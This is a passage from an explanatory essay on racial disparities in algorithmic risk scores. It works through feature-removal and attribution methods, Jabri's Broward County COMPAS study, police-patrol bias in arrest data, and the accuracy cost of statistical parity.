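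One of Workday's arguments is a crude removal test of a whole product instead of a feature. It notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the products and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the products are harmless, because it covers only people who joined the lawsuit and compares different employers instead of the same employer with and without the product. But the plaintiffs have not supplied the missing evidence either, since Workday says their expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

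The plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent*, a Massachusetts housing case, also challenged a score as a whole. Mary Louis, a black woman with a housing voucher, sued in 2022 after a landlord rejected her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and another applicant argued that the score put black and Hispanic voucher holders at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, which guarantees most of the rent. A judge let the main housing claims against SafeRent proceed in 2023. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside body validates the score.

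The settlement did not resolve whether credit history alone could have been the particular practice. The complaint about vouchers also shows a limit of looking at features one at a time, because a missing feature cannot be removed to test its effect. The only way to measure the effect of leaving it out is to add it and see whether the gap shrinks.

### Removing the feature and refitting the model

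For a feature that is in the model, the most direct test is to take it out and compare the gaps. The analyst scores the same people with and without the feature, applies the same rule for decisions, and subtracts:

effect of the feature = gap with the feature − gap without it.

In the invented court, the item's effect is 10 − 0 = 10 points. If the groups had differed by 7 points without the item, the final gap would be 17 points and the item's effect would still be 10.

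This calculation leaves the weights of the other features unchanged. A developer who drops a feature would normally refit the model, and the remaining features would then account for some of what the dropped feature predicted. Suppose the tool also includes the question "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?", which is on the COMPAS questionnaire, and gives one point to anyone with at least one such friend. Thirty people in group A and 50 in group B get this point. Of these 80 people, 56 (70%) live in high-crime areas, compared with 24 (20%) of the other 120 defendants, a difference of 50 percentage points.

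If the developer fits the score by linear regression and no other feature is related to these two, the new weight on friends' arrests follows from a standard formula. It is the old weight plus the weight of the missing item multiplied by that difference of 0.5:

1 + (2 × 0.5) = 2.

Refitting the regression without neighbourhood crime increases the weight on friends' arrests, because the two features share some predictive power. The 30 people in group A and 50 in group B with an arrested friend each get an extra point. If this point pushes one in five of them over the cut-off, the refitted tool detains 6 more people in group A and 10 more in group B than it would if the developer had deleted the item without refitting.

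| Version of the tool | Detained, A | Detained, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the neighbourhood safety item | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Item deleted, other weights unchanged | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Item deleted, model refitted | 26 | 30 | 4 |

Dropping the item now narrows the gap by 6 points instead of 10. The reduction depends on how well the remaining features can replace the item. If the questionnaire contained a duplicate of it, refitting would restore the whole gap. If no other feature were related to neighbourhood crime, the reduction would be the full 10 points. Dropping a feature can also widen a gap if the features that gain weight in the refitted model differ more between the groups than the dropped feature did.

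Both figures for the item's effect are correct. The figure of 10 measures its effect on people the tool has already scored, which is what matters for compensating them. The figure of 6 is a better forecast of what a future defendant in group B would gain if the court stopped asking the question. A developer who defends the item on the grounds that refitting would restore much of the gap is therefore making a fair point about the remedy, but has not shown that the item was harmless.

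A fair comparison should also hold the total number of detentions roughly constant. Deleting the item without refitting releases 20 people, so part of the improvement for group B comes from greater leniency towards everyone. A court that wanted to keep detaining 60 people would have to lower the cut-off, and a gap might reappear there. The refitted tool allows a fairer comparison because it results in 56 detentions.

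### Predicting the group from the features

A removal test requires access to the model, which companies often refuse. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014, formally published in 2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the data. The idea is that if nobody can work out a person's group from the features, a model that uses only those features cannot treat the groups very differently. Many fairness tools adopted the 0.8 ratio from this paper.

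The test measures how well the features predict the group by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess B | A) + P(guess A | B)].

Averaging the two error rates prevents a guesser from getting a low score just by always naming the larger group. Guessing by coin toss gives a balanced error rate of 0.5. In the invented court, someone who guesses "group B" for every yes on the neighbourhood safety item and "group A" for every no misclassifies 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so the balanced error rate is 0.3.

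To connect this measure with the 80% threshold, Feldman and colleagues treat a decision as a guess about the person's group. Let s_A and s_B be the release rates, with s_B the lower. Someone who guesses "A" for everyone released and "B" for everyone detained is wrong about a share s_B of group B and a share 1 − s_A of group A, so

BER = ½ × (1 + s_B − s_A).

If the release rates are exactly at the threshold, s_B is 0.8 times s_A, or equivalently s_A is 1.25 times s_B. Substituting this gives

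BER = ½ − s_B / 8.

The larger a tool's disparity, the more its decisions reveal about a person's group, and the lower the error in predicting the group from them. To certify a data set, the analyst trains a model to predict the group from all the other features with the lowest possible balanced error, and estimates s_B, the share of group B released, from past decisions. If the best such model has an error above ½ − s_B/8, no tool that uses these features and releases that share of group B can fall below the threshold. The certificate is unreliable if the model is weak, because it may miss a pattern that a better model would find.

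Feldman and colleagues tried the method on records of firefighters' promotion exams, German credit applications and American incomes. They repaired each data set to varying degrees and trained three types of model on it. When the data passed the test, the models' decisions almost always met the 80% threshold, and the few exceptions fell just short of it.

The certificate also depends heavily on the selection rate. If an institution releases 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the ratio is 0.5, but guessing a person's group from these decisions has a balanced error rate of 0.495, almost as bad as a coin toss. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) includes a proof that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that a company could exploit it by interviewing many minority applicants it does not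 intend to hire, which lowers the group's selection rate.

Data can fail the certification test even when the tool in use passes the four-fifths rule. The invented court releases 65% of group B, so the threshold for certification is 0.5 − 0.65/8, or about 0.42. The neighbourhood safety item alone predicts a person's group with an error of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the data fail. The actual tool passes the four-fifths rule because the ratio of its release rates is 0.65/0.75, or 0.87. The failed test shows only that somebody could build a tool from these data that fails the rule. For example, a tool that detained everyone who answered yes to the safety item would release 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

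For the same reason, a correlation with race does not show that a feature causes a disparity. The item would predict race equally well whether a yes added ten points to the score, two points or none, as seems to be the case in the COMPAS recidivism score. Even a feature with a substantial weight does not change the outcome for people whose scores are far from the cut-off. A feature with a weaker link to race can cause a larger gap if it has a heavy weight and affects many people near the cut-off. In their survey of attitudes to COMPAS, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rightly treat "causes disparity in outcomes" and "caused by sensitive group membership" as separate properties, and illustrate the second with the question about friends' arrests.

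Feldman and colleagues also proposed a repair for data that fail their test. It changes each feature's values so that both groups have the same distribution, while preserving everyone's rank within their group. In their example, women have higher test scores than men. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high within their groups, so both end up with 625. The method works less well for yes-or-no questions, because many people tie. It also repairs features one at a time, so a combination of them may still reveal a person's group. A full repair reduced the models' balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72% on the income data, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, on the German credit data. The method is now part of AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, although *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that this version handles only protected attributes with two values.

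### Dividing the gap among the features

Other methods divide the gap among all the features. This is simple when the score is a weighted sum. Each feature contributes w × (b − a) to the gap in average scores, where w is the feature's weight and a and b are its averages in groups A and B. In the invented court, 20% of group A and 60% of group B answer yes to the neighbourhood safety item, which adds two points, so it contributes 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 points. Friends' arrests contribute 1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2 points. If the other features have the same averages in both groups, the total gap is 1 point and the safety item accounts for 80% of it.

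These shares describe scores, not decisions. Deleting the item leaves a gap of 0.2 in the average score, but the earlier table shows no gap in detentions. The remaining difference is among people whose scores are too far from the cut-off for it to change whether they are detained.

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) starts from an empty model instead of a full one. To measure how fair people consider a set of features, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 200 Americans whether it was fair to use each feature, and whether it would still be fair if the feature made false predictions of high risk more common in one group. The "feature-disparity fairness" of a set is the share of respondents who accept every feature in it. If a feature increases disparity, respondents count as accepting it only if they consider it fair despite this effect.

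The definition therefore requires a rule for deciding which features increase disparity. The researchers measure disparity as the difference between white and non-white people in false positive rates, plus the difference in false negative rates (the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the model labelled low risk). They add each feature to a model with no other features, and say that it increases disparity if this measure grows by at least 5% of the difference between the empty model and the model with all the features. Because the measure compares error rates, it does not measure departure from statistical parity, although they say that other measures could be used instead. They also report that other reasonable choices of threshold and starting set gave similar results on their data.

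The starting point matters more when features overlap. Refitting the invented score with the neighbourhood safety item but without friends' arrests raises the item's weight to 2.5 and gives a gap of 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point. Refitting it with friends' arrests but without the item gives a gap of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The amount of blame that each feature receives then depends on the method:

| Method | Neighbourhood safety item | Friends' arrests | Sum |
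|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times difference in averages | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Remove from the full model and refit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Add to the empty model | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Removing friends' arrests and refitting leaves the gap at 1 point, because the refitted model relies more on the item. This method therefore attributes none of the gap to friends' arrests. Adding each feature on its own to an empty model counts the overlap twice. The two methods would differ even more if the features were identical, since removal would attribute none of the gap to either feature and addition would attribute all of it to each.

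The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, avoids both results. It averages a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. The neighbourhood safety item contributes 1 point if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after friends' arrests, so its share is 0.8. The simple weighted calculation gives the same share here only by coincidence. The shares always add up to the total, but they do not predict what would happen if the developer dropped a feature.

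Refitting a model for every combination of features is rarely practical, so software usually keeps the original model and replaces the answers treated as missing with those of other people. Some programs draw these answers from the whole population, others from people who resemble the defendant. Drawing from similar people can attribute part of a disparity to a feature that the model ignores, because that feature carries information about features the model does use. For example, this method could attribute part of a gap in COMPAS recidivism scores to the neighbourhood safety item even if the item has zero weight in the model.

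*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a metric that compares such attributions for similar people from different groups. The metric can reveal that a model relies on different features for different groups. It would probably not detect the problem in the invented court, where a yes adds two points for everyone and the gap arises because more people in group B answer yes.

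A plaintiff could challenge overlapping features together. In the invented court, removing both the neighbourhood safety item and friends' arrests eliminates the gap in average scores, and no other feature can take their place. The memorandum on *Dothard* offers some support for treating two measures of the same thing as one practice. But the defendant could reply that a person's neighbourhood and friends are different things, and Northpointe's item list leaves friends' arrests out of the Social Environment scale.

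## What neighbourhood data adds to a risk score

A court that drops the neighbourhood safety item can narrow any racial gap the item causes, but it loses whatever accuracy the answers add to its predictions. That loss could be large or almost nothing, and no published study seems to have tested the item itself. The closest evidence comes from the economist Ranae Jabri, who matched COMPAS scores to defendants' home addresses in a Florida county.

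### Why neighbourhood crime differs by race

Black and white Americans still live largely apart. Researchers measure this with the dissimilarity index, the percentage of one group that would have to move to another neighbourhood for both groups to be spread evenly across a metropolitan area. Logan and Stults (2021) calculated in *Metropolitan Segregation* that the index for black and white residents averaged 55 in the 2020 census, down from 77 in 1980. The typical black resident of a metropolitan area lives in a neighbourhood that is 41% black and 34% white, while the typical white resident lives in one that is 9% black and 69% white.

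In *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, Carlson, Logan and Won trace how this came about. As black families moved to the cities in the early twentieth century, white residents kept them out of most neighbourhoods by institutional means and sometimes by violence. From the 1950s, many white families left for suburbs that effectively excluded black households, in part through zoning rules against dense or affordable housing. Segregation peaked around 1960. Since then, neighbourhoods within cities have become more mixed, but segregation between cities and suburbs, and among suburbs, has hardly changed and now makes up almost half of the total.

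Segregation leads to differences in neighbourhood crime because the areas also differ in poverty, schooling and work, which criminologists regard as causes of crime. In Jabri's data, the average black defendant lived in a census tract (a small statistical area, usually with a few thousand residents) where 25% of people were below the poverty line, compared with 16% for the average white defendant. A black defendant and a white defendant with identical records are therefore likely to live in different kinds of places, and would often answer the neighbourhood safety item differently even if both were truthful.

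### What the item records

The answer to the neighbourhood safety item is an opinion. Nobody defines "much" crime, and the defendant decides where the neighbourhood ends, so two people on the same street can give different answers. Someone who has just moved from a more dangerous area may answer no, while a newcomer from a quiet suburb would answer yes. Defendants also have a reason to answer no if they suspect that a yes will count against them. Northpointe has acknowledged that errors can distort self-reports, and says it checks for lying, random answers and inconsistencies.

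Police statistics instead measure the offences that police know about within a fixed boundary. They are the same for everyone who lives there and do not depend on the defendant's honesty, but they do depend on what residents report and where officers patrol. Census data on a tract describe its residents' race, income and education, but not its crime. Evidence about either kind of data therefore bears only indirectly on the safety item.

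### Jabri's study of Broward County

Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, used COMPAS scores that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained for people screened in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, with records of new arrests until April 2016. Jabri took home addresses from the county clerk's records, matching the two sources by name, date of birth and date of arrest, and added census data about each defendant's home tract. The final sample had 4,775 male defendants awaiting trial, of whom 2,758 were black, 1,592 white and 425 Hispanic. Jabri excluded women because COMPAS uses separate models for them. The average black defendant lived in a tract that was 61% black, compared with 23% for the average white defendant.

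COMPAS's formula is secret, so Jabri estimated what the scores depend on with a regression:

score = a + b × (personal characteristics) + c × (tract characteristics) + error.

The personal characteristics were age, prior offences, juvenile record and the seriousness of the charge. The tract characteristics were the shares of residents who were black, Hispanic, poor, college-educated or in the labour force. Another version replaced the tract characteristics with a fixed effect, a separate constant for each tract that captures anything the defendants living there have in common.

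The tract data explained little of the overall variation in scores. The model accounted for 53.7% of the variation with tract characteristics and 51.7% without them, so they contributed 3.7% of what it explained. With fixed effects the contribution was 6.7%. But tract data accounted for between 19.2% and 23.9% of the gap between black and white defendants' average scores, depending on the version. A feature can matter little overall and still account for much of the racial gap because, on the study's averages, only about an eighth of the variation in scores is between racial groups.

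The higher estimates are less reliable because they use fixed effects, which give each tract its own constant. Of the 740 tracts in the analysis, 352 contained only one defendant. In those tracts, the constant fits the defendant's score exactly, so the estimated effect of neighbourhood includes everything about that score that the other variables don't explain.

The tract characteristics also include the area's racial make-up, which a developer is unlikely to use openly. In the simpler version of the model, poverty accounts for about 45% of the tract contribution to the gap, racial make-up 28% and education 26%, calculated by multiplying each characteristic's weight by the difference in averages. A tool that used only poverty and education might therefore widen the gap less, although those features would probably gain weight if racial make-up were left out.

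Jabri tested in two ways whether tract data help predict who will be rearrested within two years. In one test, Jabri left out COMPAS and predicted new arrests directly from the other data. Jabri measured the fit on men whose data had not been used to build the model, using a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than assigning everyone the average risk. Adding tract characteristics raised the pseudo-R² from 0.094 to 0.097 in one version of the test and left it at 0.095 in another.

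In the other test, Jabri took the COMPAS scores of half the sample, subtracted the estimated tract contribution from each, and then labelled the same number of men high risk as had originally scored 5 or more.

| | COMPAS score | Tract contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct predictions, black | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct predictions, white | 68.5% | 66.4% |
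| False positive rate, black | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, black | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False negative rate, white | 54.2% | 49.0% |

The tract contribution improved overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about five more correct predictions in a test group of roughly 1,550 men. The gain was 0.4 points in a more flexible version of the model, while fixed effects reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Jabri's introduction gives the range as −0.03 to 0.04 percentage points, but this doesn't match the tables, and the decimal point seems to be misplaced. The effect is negligible whichever figures are right.

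The effect on errors was much larger. The tract contribution raised the false positive rate by 3.2 points for black defendants and lowered it by 5.2 for white defendants, widening the gap from about 20 points to 29. The exact size of these changes is uncertain, because they probably involve only about 20 men in each group and Jabri's table gives no margins of error. Their direction is unsurprising, because the tract contribution raises black defendants' scores on average relative to white defendants'.

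Jabri's December 2019 version has the same main results and is labelled "Revision in progress". Jabri still listed the study as a working paper in a November 2021 CV.

### From tracts to the questionnaire

If the published item lists are right, the COMPAS recidivism score does not use neighbourhood crime. The tract contribution must then reflect other inputs that vary from place to place, such as unemployment, drug problems and friends' arrests, and subtracting it removes part of their effect. Jabri acknowledges that the method assumes COMPAS's unobserved inputs are unrelated to the tract, which is implausible for friends' arrests. The finding that tract data account for about a fifth of the racial gap therefore reflects everything that varies with place, and does not measure the effect of asking about neighbourhood crime.

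None of the tract characteristics measures crime either. The safety item might predict new arrests better than those characteristics do, because defendants know their own streets, or worse, because the question is vague and defendants may answer untruthfully. Only someone with the original answers could test this, by comparing a model that includes the item with one that doesn't.

The test that leaves out COMPAS avoids the problem of the secret formula and is more useful to anyone designing a new tool. It suggests that once a developer knows a man's age and record, the poverty and demographics of his tract add very little information about his risk of arrest. That result comes from men in one heavily segregated county and may not hold elsewhere.

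### Prediction and causation

Other research suggests that where people live does affect whether they reoffend. Jabri cites work by the criminologist David Kirk as part of emerging evidence that people who move to a new neighbourhood after prison reoffend less. The effect is hard to establish because people who choose to move may already be more determined to stay out of trouble. A convincing study needs people who moved for reasons outside their control, such as a disaster that destroyed their homes or a lottery that gave them a housing voucher.

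An effect of this kind is consistent with Jabri's results, because a feature can cause an outcome without improving predictions of it. A feature predicts rearrest if people with it are rearrested at a different rate from people without it, and it causes rearrest if changing it would change how often they are rearrested. Suppose growing up in a high-crime area makes a boy much more likely to get into fights. If some of those fights have led to arrests by the time he is 25, a tool that counts his arrests already reflects much of the area's influence. Adding his neighbourhood to the tool then improves its predictions only slightly, even though growing up there made him more likely to be arrested.

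A criminal record may also affect where someone lives. People with records often have little choice but to rent in cheap areas, some of which have a lot of crime. Neighbourhood crime could then predict rearrest even if it had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

A need scale is useful only if it measures causes of reoffending. For example, Northpointe suggests helping people with high Social Environment scores to move, which will reduce reoffending only if the neighbourhood contributes to it. Kirk's research therefore supports asking about the neighbourhood to choose what help to offer. It does not show that the answer belongs in a risk score, which only has to predict reoffending. That depends on how much the answer improves predictions based on what the tool already includes.

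Even a fall in rearrests among people who move can be ambiguous. They may commit fewer crimes in the new place, or the police there may catch them less often.

### How patrols affect the record

Suppose 1,000 people return from jail to each of two areas, and 400 in each commit a new offence within two years. The police catch half of the offenders in the first area, which has many patrols, and a quarter in the second.

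| | Many patrols | Few patrols |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit a new offence | 400 | 400 |
| Arrested for it | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded reoffending | 20% | 10% |

Recorded reoffending is twice as high in the first area, although people behave the same way in both. The area's crime statistics will be too high for the same reason, at least for offences such as drug dealing that the police mostly discover themselves. A model trained on these records will associate living in the first area with double the risk, which is correct for arrest but not for crime. If the police then use the statistics to decide where to patrol, next year's records will seem to confirm the pattern.

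There is good evidence that police presence differs with the racial makeup of a neighbourhood. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) used 2017 location data to follow the phones of nearly 10,000 likely patrol officers in 21 large US cities. It identified officers by their movements from home to a police station, around the city, back to the station and home again. Within a city, officers spent about 5% more time in a neighbourhood for every additional 10 percentage points in its share of black residents. Differences in population, income, education, civic engagement and homicides explained only about a third of this disparity.

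Arrests followed a similar pattern in the six cities where Chen and colleagues had arrest data. Neighbourhoods with a black share 10 percentage points higher had about 21% more arrests. After adjusting for the same local conditions, they attributed 57% of the remaining difference to officers spending more time in those neighbourhoods and 43% to officers making more arrests per hour there.

These figures do not prove that the police arrest more people for the same conduct. Homicides are the best-recorded crimes but only a rough guide to other crimes, and the researchers say that unmeasured differences in crime could explain part of the pattern. *Policing Socio-Geographic Boundaries and Inequality* compares policing with crime more directly. It reports that police activity in seven US cities is higher along the boundaries between racially different areas, and higher than the observed crime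 there would suggest.

Comparisons of police records with independent measures of conduct are more persuasive. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two such studies. The first used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. It found that black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did so, because the police concentrated on certain places. The second measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

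Extra patrols can deter crime, so they do not always increase the amount recorded. In a later study, *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri examined a large urban jurisdiction where an algorithm chose where officers patrolled. The extra police presence reduced serious property and violent crime, but it also had racially disproportionate effects on arrests, both for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion.

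Patrols affect the neighbourhood safety item less directly than they affect police statistics, because the defendant supplies the answer. But a resident who often sees arrests may still conclude that crime is common. More importantly, developers usually weight an answer by how well it predicts later arrests, so an item that only identified heavily patrolled areas would look like a useful predictor.

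The same problem affects the small, 0.3-point gain in accuracy that Jabri measured. The calculation assumes that people who commit crimes are equally likely to be arrested whatever their race. If that is false, part of the gain may come from predicting police activity. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving location out could then even improve predictions of actual crime.

### The comparison with criminal history

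Critics of risk tools argue that harm to racial minorities will offset the benefits for crime control, an objection that *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* takes up in a study of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Criminal history is open to this objection as well. In Jabri's sample, black men had an average of 4.4 prior offences and white men 2.2. In the model with tract characteristics, each prior offence adds 0.092 standard deviations to the COMPAS score, so the difference in records contributes

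0.092 × (4.36 − 2.22) = 0.20

standard deviations to a total gap of 0.69, or about 29%. That is more than the tract characteristics contribute. But prior offences also do far more to predict new arrests.

| | Prior offences | Tract characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the black–white gap in scores | 29% | 21% |
| Share of the explained variation in scores | 29% | 3.7% |
| Fall in pseudo-R² if dropped | 0.036 to 0.043 | 0 to 0.003 |

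The full model's pseudo-R² is only about 0.096. Dropping prior offences would reduce it by roughly two-fifths, while dropping the tract characteristics would reduce it by at most about 3%. Choosing which feature to remove solely by its contribution to the gap would mean removing prior offences first, although this would weaken the predictions much more than removing the tract characteristics.

The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the share of the gap is calculated from weights in the full model, while the other rows are calculated by removing the feature and refitting. When Jabri dropped the tract characteristics and refitted the model, the weight of each prior offence rose from 0.092 to 0.099. That change alone would restore about a tenth of the tract characteristics' contribution to the gap. But the difference in predictive power is too large for this to explain.

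Ciccolini (2018), in *Actuarial Injustice*, found that criminal history similarly dominated a New York City tool for predicting felony arrests before trial. Only one of the tool's eight inputs, whether the defendant had been arrested before, was a significant predictor. A new model that used only the number of prior arrests performed as well as the original.

Ciccolini concludes that such tools predict police activity instead of crime, since they use police records as both inputs and outcome. This weakens the case for using criminal history. A man with four arrests in a heavily patrolled area may have committed no more crime than a man with two arrests elsewhere, and heavy patrols also make his next arrest more likely. The figures therefore show that prior offences predict arrests well, but not how much better they predict crime than neighbourhood data does.

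### Tools that leave neighbourhood out

Many common risk tools do not use location, according to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. The COMPAS recidivism score appears to be one of them. The Ohio Risk Assessment System is an exception. According to Jabri, it includes the neighbourhood among the risk factors that can change over time.

Some of the reasons for leaving out neighbourhood data are practical. Court staff often have to score a tool quickly by hand, so its inputs must be easy to obtain, as Ciccolini notes. Circumstances that can change also tend to predict reoffending less well than fixed facts, so developers who care mainly about accuracy often cut them. Researchers also object on principle. Jabri argues that defendants may have little control over where they live and that a neighbourhood can stand in for race. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn that location may reflect how the police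 work.

A tool that leaves out a person's neighbourhood can still pick up some of the same information by asking about their friends, since people often make friends near home. The Ohio system and two other popular tools, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised and the Wisconsin Risk-Needs Assessment, take account of a person's companions.

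## What equal outcomes cost in accuracy

Judging by Jabri's results, a court would lose almost no accuracy by leaving neighbourhood data out of a risk score. Statistical parity requires much more than removing one feature. If the groups' base rates differ, any predictor that satisfies it must make some mistakes.

### Parity and the perfect predictor

Suppose a court assesses 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 200 people in group A and 400 in group B will reoffend. A perfect predictor flags exactly those 600 people as high risk. Statistical parity rules this out because the court would flag 20% of one group and 40% of the other. If the court still wants to flag 600 people, it must flag 300 in each group. It then wrongly flags 100 people in group A and misses 100 future offenders in group B. These 200 errors among 2,000 people raise the error rate from zero to 10%.

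The court can shift these errors between the groups but cannot eliminate them. If it flags 200 people in each group, it makes no mistakes in group A but misses 200 people in group B. If it flags 400 in each, it wrongly flags 200 people in group A and makes no mistakes in group B. Either way, the two groups' error rates add up to 20 percentage points, the difference between their base rates.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no method of prediction can do better. Under parity,

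error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|,

where p_A and p_B are the base rates. The proof takes two steps. Within a group, the share of people flagged can differ from the share who reoffend only because of mistakes, so the difference cannot exceed the error rate. Parity means that the flagged share, r, is the same in both groups, which gives

|p_A − r| ≤ error_A and |p_B − r| ≤ error_B.

The distance from p_A to p_B cannot be greater than the distance from p_A to r plus the distance from r to p_B. Therefore

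|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − r| + |r − p_B| ≤ error_A + error_B.

So at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. This bound doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so the overall error rate can be low when most of the errors are in the smaller group. For example, group A might have 9,000 people and a base rate of 20%, and group B 1,000 people and a base rate of 40%. If a court flags 20% of each group and its only mistakes are the 200 people it misses in group B, its error rate is 2% overall but 20% for group B.

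The four-fifths rule is weaker than parity and requires fewer errors. The perfect predictor releases 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75, so it fails the rule. To pass, the court only has to release 40 future offenders in group B, compared with the 200 errors that full parity requires.

For a tool as inaccurate as COMPAS, however, the bound is too low to show whether parity would add errors. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data reoffended within two years. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 12 points. In Jabri's sample from the same county, COMPAS was wrong about 41% of black men and 31.5% of white men, which already adds up to more than 72 points. Finding out whether parity would add to these errors requires comparing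 the best possible decisions with and without it.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, made this comparison for detention before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.25, for example, it is worth detaining four people to prevent one crime. The net benefit of detaining someone is then

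p − c,

which is positive only if p is greater than c. To get the largest total benefit, the court should detain everyone whose risk is above c and release everyone else. The defendant's race does not appear in the formula, so the best rule uses the same threshold for every group.

The best rule under parity detains an equal share of each group, starting with the riskiest people in each. If the groups have different distributions of risk, this normally requires different thresholds. Suppose the court detains black defendants with a risk of 20% or more and white defendants with a risk of 10% or more. It will release a black defendant whose risk is 18% and detain a white defendant whose risk is 12%. Swapping the two would leave the number of detentions unchanged and prevent 0.06 more violent crimes on average. Such swaps are available as long as there are people between the two thresholds,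 but not under a single threshold.

Equal outcomes can conflict with accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in group A has a 30% risk, while half of group B has a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Both base rates are 30%, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. But detaining everyone whose risk is above 40% would detain half of group B and nobody from group A. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk.

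A single threshold is appealing as a principle of fairness because it holds everyone to the same standard, but it is only as fair as the scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both black and white defendants, 20% reoffend. The official gives black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the differences among white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. These scores are calibrated, yet a threshold of 30% detains only black defendants. There is no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose, but a carelessly built model could have a similar effect.

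### The estimates for Broward County

To measure the loss from requiring parity, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records compiled by ProPublica. They kept black and white defendants who had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of arrest and whose outcomes were clear, meaning they either were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. This left 3,377 people.

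They then trained their own model on every available feature except race, because COMPAS scores are coarse and had not been fitted to Broward County. When comparing a person who was later arrested for a violent crime with one who was not, the new model gave the first a higher score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. For each fairness condition, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS had scored 5 or higher. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, setting the thresholds on 70% of the records and measuring the results on the rest.

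| Condition | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here describes people whom the court would release if it considered only public safety. With a single threshold, which is the safest rule, the court detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so it releases 60% and 82%. The ratio of those release rates is 0.73, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

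The court detains 30% of defendants, so the 17% of detainees whom it would release under the single threshold are about 5% of all defendants. Under parity, the court jails them and releases the same number of riskier people.

The 9% increase is relative to the violent crime that released defendants commit under the single threshold, which makes it look larger than the change in accuracy. If the court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and the police later arrest 10% of those released for violence, there are 70 arrests, and a 9% increase adds about six. The court also detains about six more people who would have done no harm, so overall accuracy falls by about 1.3 percentage points. Readers may accept parity more readily when they see the 1.3-point loss of accuracy than when they see the 9% increase in violent crime, although both figures describe the same decisions.

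The calculation covers only immediate effects and assumes that every detention does equal harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without dependants. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, objects more broadly to equating an algorithm's accuracy with public safety, and cites research finding that detention before trial makes people more likely to reoffend. If so, every rule in the table prevents less crime than the estimates imply. But all of them detain 30% of defendants, so this is mainly a reason to detain fewer people rather than to divide detentions differently between groups.

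### Equal error rates are a different demand

The second row of the table concerns errors, as did ProPublica's 2016 complaint about COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true.

Let V be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each person whom the tool flags correctly, it flags (1 − V)/V people wrongly. The correctly flagged people make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. Dividing the wrongly flagged by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

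FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × (1 − FNR).

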